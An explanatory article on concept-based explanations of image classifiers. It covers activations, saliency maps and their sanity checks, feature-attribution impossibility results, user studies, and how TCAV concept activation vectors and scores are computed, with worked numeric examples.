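# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and the Net2Vec concept vectors

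## What happens inside an image classifier, and what is there to explain?

A concept-based explanation of a neural network uses familiar words, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "blue", to describe what the network has learned to recognise. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make trained networks understandable. A common kind of explanation for an image classifier marks the pixels that mattered to a prediction. In the late 2010s, two groups of researchers looked for concepts instead, and represented each concept as a vector, or list of numbers, inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how far a prediction such as "zebra" depends on a concept such as "striped". *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) used similar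 vectors to study how many of a network's internal units it takes to encode a concept, and which concepts the network encodes in similar ways.

Both methods operate on the numbers that a network computes as it turns an image into an answer.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a category. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its makers trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, a set of seven such networks cut the error rate in that year's ImageNet competition from 26.2% to 15.3%. (An answer counted as an error if the true label was not among the five best guesses.)

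AlexNet is old and, with some 60 million adjustable weights, very small by today's standards. It is still the best worked example because much of the founding research on concepts used it. Fong and Vedaldi ran most of their experiments on AlexNet. It was also a main test case in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which matched single units of a network to concepts and assembled the labelled images that Fong and Vedaldi later used. Kim and colleagues worked on two later networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which share AlexNet's basic design.

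A photograph enters AlexNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 in all. Eight layers follow, and the first five are convolutional, meaning they consist of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the number under it and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product. For example, the dot product of (3, 1) and (2, −1) is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5.

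A small example from an MIT course shows how a filter slides over an image. The "image" is a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter has three weights, −1 1 −1. Over the stretch 1 1 1 the filter gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, and over 0 1 0 it gives 1. Along the whole row the results are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. AlexNet follows each convolution with a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. After that step, the only nonzero result left here is the 1, which marks the bright pixel with dark neighbours on both sides, so this filter detects isolated bright pixels.

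A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A filter produces one activation at each position it visits, and these activations form a grid called the filter's activation map. The map shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly.

Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time until its answers fit the labels, and researchers find out only afterwards what the filters detect. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, and most of them respond to edges at some angle, fine repeated lines or blobs of contrasting colour. Each later layer applies its filters to the activation maps of the layer before it instead of to the pixels, so a deep filter can respond to a combination of simpler patterns. When Bau and colleagues compared AlexNet's layers, they found mostly colours and textures in the first two and more objects and parts of objects in the fifth.

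The fifth layer has 256 filters, each producing a 13 by 13 map of activations, so one photograph yields 43,264 numbers. The network shrinks its maps along the way, so this grid is much coarser than the photograph, and each of its 169 cells depends on a large patch of the picture. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues examined filter 151 of this layer in a network of the same type. The nine images with the highest activations all show human faces, but the filter also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Although ImageNet has no category called "face", the network learned to detect faces, presumably because they help to tell other things apart. Filter 2 is less specific, responding most strongly to the faces of dogs and also to flowers on a blanket.

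Three fully connected layers follow the fifth layer. Each of their units takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one for each category. The last layer's outputs are the class scores, or logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the category with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With only two categories and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12.

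Explanations usually use the logit of a class rather than its probability. As Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization*, a probability can rise just because the competing classes have become less likely. The logit more closely reflects the evidence for the class itself.

Anyone with a copy of the network can print every weight and activation in this calculation, but a person can't make sense of the 43,264 activations in a single layer. Kim and colleagues describe the network's state as a point in a space whose axes are things like pixel values and activations, while people think in a different space, whose axes are concepts. They define an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second. They use only linear functions, the simplest kind, which just multiply by weights and add.

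### Activations as points, mixtures of units as directions

The word "space" is literal here. Suppose a layer had only two units, one that responds to wheels and one to fur. A photograph that produces activations of 3 and 1 is then the point (3, 1) on a graph with wheels along one axis and fur along the other. Each additional unit adds an axis, and although we can't draw 256 axes, the arithmetic is the same. Olah and colleagues call the result activation space.

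The number of axes in a convolutional layer depends on what one counts as a unit. Kim and colleagues join all of a layer's activation maps into one long vector, which would have 43,264 axes for AlexNet's fifth layer. Fong and Vedaldi give each filter a single weight for all positions, which makes 256 axes. A wheel on the left of the picture and a wheel on the right therefore fall on different axes in the long vector but on the same axis in the short one.

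A direction in activation space is a mixture of units in fixed proportions. The direction (1, 0) is the wheel unit alone, and (2, −1) is two parts wheel minus one part fur. The dot product measures how far an image lies along a direction. Along (2, −1), the photograph at (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 = 5, while one at (1, 2) scores 2 − 2 = 0. AlexNet's activations never fall below zero, but negative weights are still useful because they let a unit count as evidence against a concept. A concept vector is a direction that researchers have chosen to represent a concept.

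Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match, regardless of their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because the second vector is twice the first. It is 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

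A linear classifier uses a direction to sort inputs into "yes" and "no". It takes the dot product of the input with a set of weights, adds a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. With weights (2, −1) and a constant of −3, the photograph at (3, 1) gets 5 − 3 = 2, a yes, and the photograph at (1, 2) gets 0 − 3 = −3, a no. On the graph paper, the points where the total is zero form a straight line that separates the yeses from the noes. The weights, drawn as an arrow, are at right angles to that line and point towards the yeses. This geometry makes concept vectors possible. When a linear classifier is trained to tell activations from images with a concept apart from activations from images without it, its weights give a direction towards the concept.

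Some classifiers also output a degree of confidence, computed with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, favoring neither answer. The total of 2 above becomes 0.88, and the total of −3 becomes 0.05.

### Gradients and saliency maps

To understand the pixel-based explanations that concept methods set out to improve on, we also need the gradient. A gradient lists, for each input of a function, how fast the output would change if that input increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. For example, suppose a function multiplies its two inputs, which are 2 and 5. Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the output from 10 to 10.05, five times the change in the input. Raising the second by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, twice the change in the input. The gradient at this point is therefore (5, 2). At the point (1,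 1) it would be (1, 1), so a gradient describes a function only near the given input.

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show how much each pixel mattered to one prediction. It is the best-known form of feature attribution, which explains a prediction by scoring the importance of each input feature. The simplest method, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), starts with a hypothetical classifier whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights explain that score, since a pixel with a large positive or negative weight has a large influence on it. A real network is highly nonlinear, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates its class score well, and the weights in that approximation are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels.

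To make a map for a photograph of a dog, one runs the photograph through the network, takes the logit for the dog's class, and computes how that logit would respond to a small change in each of the 150,528 input numbers. Back-propagation, which is also used in training, computes all these gradients in a single backward pass through the layers. Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest, so a pixel with the values 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a brightness of 0.7 in the map. The map therefore shows which pixels the logit is sensitive to, but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower it.

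The bright areas tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with a network trained only on category labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had trained on object positions. That is a respectable result for a by-product of classification, and it supports the idea that these gradients carry information about where the evidence lies. But a heat map that highlights a zebra's flank doesn't show whether the stripes, the colours or the outline made the difference.

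### What counts as a concept

In this line of research, a concept is a property that people have a word for and can show by examples, such as "dog", "striped", "wooden", "kitchen" or "blue". The property can be of any kind, but it must have examples, because they are all the method receives. Kim and colleagues give the example of defining "curly" by collecting pictures of curly hairstyles and curly textures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The concept need not be one of the categories the network was trained to recognize, so a doctor or an engineer can ask about a property that the network's makers never thought of. The definition excludes patterns that the network has learned but people have no word for, however much the network relies on them.

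A probe dataset is a set of labelled examples that researchers use to find a concept in a trained network. They keep the network's weights frozen, run the probe images through it, record the activations, and look for a pattern in them that goes with the label. They also need images without the concept for comparison, and Kim and colleagues often use random photographs for this.

Fong and Vedaldi used a much larger probe dataset called Broden, which Bau and colleagues had assembled from several existing collections. It has more than 60,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts, including eleven basic colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Bau and colleagues merged the original labels so that each corresponds to an English word, and discarded any with fewer than ten images. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel labelled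 "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Labels for textures and scenes apply to the whole image, because it makes little sense to assign a scene such as a kitchen to particular pixels.

The probe dataset limits what researchers can find. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit may respond reliably to something people would recognise at once, but it will score poorly if Broden has no label for that thing.

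## Why explain a prediction by concepts instead of pixels?

Kim and colleagues begin their case for concepts by noting that a network works in a different space from the one people think in. A heat map stays in the network's space, so the reader has to translate bright pixels into concepts. An interpretation, as they define it, does this translation for the reader. They acknowledge that it may miss some of what the network computes and that no method will cover every concept people have.

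One option is to train a model that people can understand from the start. That takes a lot of extra work for anyone who already has a network that works well, so Kim and colleagues looked for a method that works on trained networks. Their four goals were that it should need little or no expertise in machine learning (accessibility), handle any concept a user defines (customization), work without retraining or altering the network (plug-in readiness), and describe how the network treats a whole class of images with a single number (global quantification).

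Saliency maps also work on trained networks, so criticisms of them concern customization and global quantification. Each map covers one picture. To learn how a network recognises cats in general, someone has to look through many maps and form an impression. The ears may be bright in one cat's map and dim in another's, which leaves their overall importance unclear. The user also can't choose a concept for a saliency map to test. With TCAV, the user supplies pictures of the concept and gets one number, the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept.

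However, because users choose the concepts, TCAV misses any that nobody thought to test, while a heat map can draw attention to something unexpected, such as a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to methods that need labelled concepts. TCAV also scores a whole class, but a doctor deciding about one patient's scan needs an explanation of that scan.

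### The caption experiment

To compare the two kinds of explanation, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose predictions they could already explain. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the right class, so a network could classify the image from the caption alone. In the other versions, each caption had a fixed chance, called the noise level, of being replaced with a random word such as "rabbit". At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced, and at 100% the captions were useless. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

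They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it had learned to use the picture instead of relying on the caption. For cabs, the networks used the picture at every noise level. For cucumbers, some used the picture and others relied on the caption, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise level.

For TCAV, the researchers made an "image" concept from each class's pictures and a "caption" concept from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracy results. The image concept scored high for cabs throughout, and its score for cucumbers rose with the noise level.

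To find out what saliency maps convey, they recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker judged either the network trained with 0% noise or the one trained with 100% noise, using maps made by two methods. Integrated Gradients fades the photograph in from a blank image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from the blank. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Each worker completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a ten-point scale, and then rated their own confidence.

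Workers identified the more important concept from the maps only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption or picked the wrong one. For cab images, in the network trained with reliable captions, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network had learned to use the picture. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one method's maps led them to the right answer, the other method's maps did not.

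This is a bad result for saliency maps, particularly because the test should have suited them. The caption and the object were in different parts of the photograph, and heat maps show location. But the experiment doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, because none of the workers saw a TCAV score. The researchers compared the scores with the ground truth themselves, but judged the maps by how the workers interpreted them. A fairer test would have given a second group the TCAV scores and asked the same questions. That group would probably have done well because each score comes with the concept's name, but also partly because the researchers had already picked out the two concepts that mattered.

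The ground truth is also only approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that a network doesn't need them, but it may still use them when they are present. A network trained on perfectly reliable captions might well use both the captions and the rest of the image, in which case some of the workers' answers that were counted as wrong were partly right.

### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

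A saliency map can look convincing for reasons that have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Kim co-wrote. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained Inception V3 with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working down. A map that explains the trained network should look very different after this change. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

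When the researchers randomised the network's layers, the plain gradient maps introduced by Simonyan and colleagues changed as they should. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp outlines without a trained network. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird can easily take it as proof that the network recognised the bird.

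In the Integrated Gradients maps, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the photograph can still be seen in the map even when the gradients are noise. This method produced half of the maps in the caption study. Lettering has many sharp edges, which may be one reason the workers thought the captions mattered.

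*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises these tests, arguing that their outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, because its map changed visibly for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation. Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method in that setting, but passing is not enough to establish that it is reliable, since a map can depend on the network and still mislead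 its reader.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a person can infer from an attribution about how the model would behave if a feature changed, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. It proves that for a popular family of methods, such inferences may be no better than guessing.

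The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and the model's average output for some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

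The problem is visible in a model with one input, a baseline of 0 and an example of 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Model A's output always equals its input. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 2 by the halfway point and then falls, passing through 1 at the example. Both models get an attribution of 1, yet a small increase in the input from 1 would raise A's output and lower B's. The attribution mixes the model's behaviour near the example with its behaviour far away, so it can't be used to determine either one.

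The theorem generalises this to any rule that decides, from the attribution alone, whether a model has a certain behaviour near an example. The rule's sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it rules the behaviour out when it is absent. For complete and linear attribution methods, the two can't add up to more than 1, the same total as tossing a coin. The result holds for neural networks and any other class of models flexible enough to include curves like B's.

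This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular datasets, such as credit records. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

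The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because a gradient by definition correctly describes the effect of small enough changes. It doesn't count against TCAV either, since TCAV relies on gradients, but both methods describe only small changes. The theorem is also no argument for concepts as such. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that if a model's output can't change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

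*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scoring them one by one fails even for very simple functions, but scoring them in groups can work. A group of pixels that covers a wheel is close to a concept, though it has no name.

### Do explanations help people?

Heat maps did better in the largest of the user studies than in the caption experiment. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether they could learn to predict a network's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without an explanation. While studying, some participants saw heat maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network.

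In one task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had studied without maps predicted 63% of its answers, and people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84%. In another task, the network sorted the leaves of two plant families that most people can't tell apart, and plain gradient maps improved people's accuracy in predicting its answers by about 13% on average. In the third, the network often confused two similar species, the kit fox and the red fox, and none of the six kinds of heat map helped people predict its answers.

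Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the fox task because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. A map may highlight the ears of both animals without showing whether their shape, width or colour made the difference. Across the three tasks, the more alike the two classes' highlighted regions looked, the less the maps helped. Three tasks are too few to prove the explanation, but it fits Kim and colleagues' argument. It also suggests that their argument doesn't apply when the network's mistake is to look at the snow, since a map is enough to show that.

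Concept-based explanations don't always help people identify what a network uses to make a prediction. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues trained a network to tell apart images of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The position of the legs defined the animals, but colour and block shape were also partly predictive. The researchers asked 240 people which of five attributes the network used. People who saw only a grid of images sorted by the network's output answered 81% correctly, compared with about 32% for people who saw concepts, which is worse than guessing.

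Unlike TCAV's concepts, these came from an algorithm that extracted them from the activations. Participants saw each concept as a row of example images with a highlighted region and no name. When the highlight covered the whole animal, they couldn't tell whether it stood for colour, shape or posture. The highlights were in effect heat maps, and posed the same difficulty. The study had no group with ordinary heat maps and none with named concepts, so its results are evidence only against unnamed concepts.

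More recent studies don't settle which kind of explanation serves people better. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) showed the same 24 people heat maps, concepts and prototypes (typical examples). But its explanations of bird classifications were mock-ups, so they can test how people understand a format but not whether it gives them an accurate picture of a network.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then compute their answer from those predictions. Kim and colleagues did not use this built-in approach. Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees used one of these models to diagnose skin conditions, and 104 other people used one as an adviser at blackjack. Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more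 often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and their trust was sometimes misplaced. The skin model was right on only seven of the study's ten images. Some participants saw heat maps as well as concepts, but no group saw heat maps alone.

*LLEXICORP* (2025) adds written summaries to pictures of concepts, and 75% of its participants found the summaries helpful. However, people can find an explanation helpful without learning anything true from it. The evidence from user studies of feature attributions is also mixed, according to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

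### Joining "where" to "what"

Heat maps alone don't show what a highlighted region means, and concept scores alone don't show where in the picture the concept appears. Several methods now combine the two by producing a separate heat map for each concept, though *SketchXplain* (2026) still describes the two kinds of explanation as having these complementary gaps.

Concept Relevance Propagation, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The newer method passes these shares back only through a chosen filter and blocks the other filters in that layer. This produces a heat map for that filter alone, and the values in the map add up to the filter's contribution to the prediction. To find out what the filter detects,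 Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction and crop them to the relevant parts.

Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates age from faces. For three people of different ages, the ordinary heat maps all highlight the eyes, but the filters behind those maps respond to large irises for a child, more visible white of the eye for a young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for someone over 60. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a speckled woodpecker, the ordinary map highlights mainly the head, but the separate maps show that a dotted texture on the body contributed most. In their user study, the method had advantages over several traditional heat maps.

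In these examples, the researchers chose names such as "red spot" and "dots" by interpreting the collected images. Concept Relevance Propagation starts from a filter, which a person then has to name, while TCAV starts from a named concept and looks for it in the network. This makes Concept Relevance Propagation better for exploring, but the names are guesses, and the method assumes that single filters correspond to concepts.

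*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from concept names but generates them automatically. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model, which outlines the part of an image that matches a phrase, then looks for each attribute in the class's photographs. *ConEx* drops attributes that the segmentation model finds too rarely or that cover too little of the object, which leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. For each concept, it collects 100 image segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The concept vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

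To explain a prediction about a photograph, ConEx uses each concept's vector to map where the network detects that concept, and multiplies the map by the relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. The result highlights only regions that contain the concept and also mattered to the prediction. ConEx then blanks out each concept's region, measures how much the class's probability falls, and uses the drop as that concept's weight in a combined map.

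Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx's combined maps with eight saliency methods in two standard tests. The insertion test reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the class's probability rises, while the deletion test removes them first and measures how quickly it falls. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, compared with 58.0 for the best saliency method and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. For deletion, where lower is better, ConEx scored 8.5, compared with 9.5 for the best saliency method and 12.7 for Grad-CAM.

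Explaining a prediction by concepts therefore need not make the explanation less accurate about location, although ConEx's lead over the best heat map is small. Part of that lead may come from ConEx's design, since the method sets its weights by blanking out regions, much as the deletion test does. Both tests score only the choice of pixels, so they would give the same result even if every concept had the wrong name.

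A study with 58 people came closer to testing whether the concepts mean something to people. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates, each shown as a set of example images. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, against 58% and 34% with two earlier methods that find concepts automatically. All three methods use concepts, so this study doesn't compare concepts with heat maps either. ConEx can build concept vectors for transformers, but so far it can show where a concept appears in an image only for convolutional networks.

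## How does TCAV measure whether a prediction depends on a concept?

TCAV examines one concept, one class and one layer of a trained network at a time. For example, it can measure the share of zebra photographs whose zebra logit would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly towards "striped". This requires a direction that represents "striped" and a way to measure how the logit changes along it.

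### Finding the direction

The analyst trains a linear classifier to distinguish the chosen layer's activations for pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, from its activations for random pictures. The concept activation vector, or CAV, points in the direction of the classifier's weights, perpendicular to its decision boundary. Kim and colleagues scale it to a length of 1 so that only its direction matters.

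In a layer with 43,264 axes, a linear classifier can separate almost any 30 pictures from any 30 others, whatever they show, so perfect accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show that it has learned a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore measured the classifier's accuracy on pictures held back from training.

They also checked the vectors by eye. First, they sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because many of the CEOs wore suits and ties. A CAV can evidently reflect things that often appear with the concept but aren't part of it. They then started from a random image and adjusted it until its activations lay as far as possible along a CAV. The CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that resembled those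 things.

### From the direction to the score

The part of the network above the chosen layer is a function that turns the layer's activations into a class's logit. Its gradient at a given photograph lists how fast the logit would change with each activation. The directional derivative combines these rates into one number, the rate at which the logit changes when all the activations move together along the CAV. Write f(x) for the activations of photograph x, h for the function from activations to the logit, and v for the CAV. The photograph's sensitivity to the concept is then

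S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The analyst only has to compute the right-hand side, which is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which S(x) is above zero.

Suppose a layer has three units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the class has four photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient of the logit | Sensitivity | Above zero? |
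|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| B | (0.5, −0.25, 1) | 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.1 | yes |
| C | (−1, 0.5, 0) | −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2 | no |
| D | (0, 1, −1) | 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The third unit doesn't affect the score, however strongly the logit depends on it, because its weight in the CAV is zero.

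Photograph B's 0.1 counts as much as D's 0.8. If all four sensitivities were 0.001, the score would be 1, even though the logit would hardly respond to the concept. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as a "no", so a score of 0 can mean either that the concept always lowers the class's logit or that it never affects it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could also use the size of the sensitivities, but they count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class.

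The gradients in the table differ from photograph to photograph because the layers above are nonlinear. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that when the layers above are linear, the score can only be 0 or 1. In many image classifiers, each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant. The gradient at that layer is the list of weights for the class, which is the same for every photograph. Every sensitivity is therefore the same dot product, so a score of 1 at this layer is not independent evidence from hundreds of photographs.

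### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions. Suppose that, in a layer with two units, the activations for photographs of brown hair centre on (8, 6), those for black hair on (6, 8), and those for random photographs near (0, 0). The two CAVs are then roughly (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.96. For a photograph with the gradient (1, 0.5), the sensitivities are 1.1 for brown hair and 1.0 for black hair. Both are positive, so TCAV counts them equally.

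A relative CAV separates such concepts. The analyst trains the classifier on brown hair against black hair, without random pictures, and gets a direction close to (0.71, −0.71). The sensitivity along it is about 0.35, so moving from black hair towards brown would raise the logit. With more than two concepts, the analyst compares each with all the others together, for example stripes with a mixture of dotted and meshed textures.

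Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, and the resulting scores depend on which other concepts are in the comparison. A low relative score for dots means that replacing stripes or mesh with dots would usually lower the class's logit, but dots might not lower it compared with a plain surface.

### Ruling out accidental results

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, so a meaningless one can produce a high score by chance. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time, and compute a score from each fit. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent. A two-sided t-test then checks whether their average differs from 0.5, the value expected when a direction has no consistent effect, given how much the scores vary. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which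 makes the threshold stricter when a study runs several tests. They divide the threshold by two, so 5% becomes 2.5%, and report only results that pass.

In GoogLeNet, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one of the middle layers but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed at that layer, "striped" always ranked as the most important concept.

The test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, but not whether the difference is large. With 500 scores that have a standard deviation of 0.1, even an average of 0.52 is significantly different from 0.5. The test also can't detect unrepresentative concept pictures, such as striped objects that all happen to be shirts, because all 500 fits use the same concept pictures and change only the random ones.

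### Results on two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues computed scores for every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of Inception V3. Some of the scores showed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Anyone could have guessed these results without looking at the network, so they are a useful check on the method but weak evidence that it reveals how a network works.

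The result for dumbbells is more informative. With just 30 pictures of each concept, the researchers found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Google researchers had noticed in 2015 that when they generated images of what a network recognized as a dumbbell, the images included an arm, and TCAV quantified this association.

Both networks were sensitive to gender and race, although neither had training labels for them. The concept "female" scored high for the class "apron". The scores for "ping-pong ball" confirmed other researchers' earlier finding that the class was strongly associated with people of a particular race. This association grew stronger towards the final layers, whereas stripes affected the zebra score from earlier layers on. Kim and colleagues think the scores near the output reflect a more direct influence on the prediction.

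They also tried TCAV on images designed to fool a network. They altered random noise and photographs of other things until the network classified nearly all of them as zebras. Real zebra photographs had high scores for "striped", while the altered images had a different pattern of scores. The researchers suggest that unusual scores could help detect such images, but the experiment was small and they don't present it as a defence.

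### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for particular signs, so the researchers used those signs as concepts. They also discussed the results with a medical expert.

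At level 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for a feature with no diagnostic value. At level 1, the score was rightly high for microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. But it was also high for another type of finding, labelled HMA in the study, which is more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and Kim and colleagues consider the HMA score consistent with this error. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

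The score suggests that the network separates the two levels differently from doctors, but it doesn't show why the network overestimated the disease. The score describes the logit for level 1, so a high value means that more HMA would push the network towards level 1. That would more naturally explain the opposite error, in which the network grades level 2 eyes as level 1.

A later study found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, trained their own network, which graded 81% of test images correctly. They tested six abnormalities, using 45 images with each abnormality and 20 sets of 45 images without it. They balanced the other abnormalities between the images with and without the tested one, so that its CAV would not pick up the others.

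Under the diagnostic criteria, microaneurysms should be the only abnormality at level 1, and they had the highest score at that level. At level 2, the highest score was for IRMA, a blood vessel abnormality that doctors associate mainly with level 3. The network may give IRMA too much weight at level 2, but the CAV may also be poor, because only one of the researchers' datasets had labels for IRMA, covering 159 images. When a score departs from medical rules, someone still has to check both the network and the CAV for errors.

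### Why repeated runs disagree

Every new set of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV, and the score can change with it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and so reach different conclusions about the same network. They try to determine how many random pictures and how many runs are enough.

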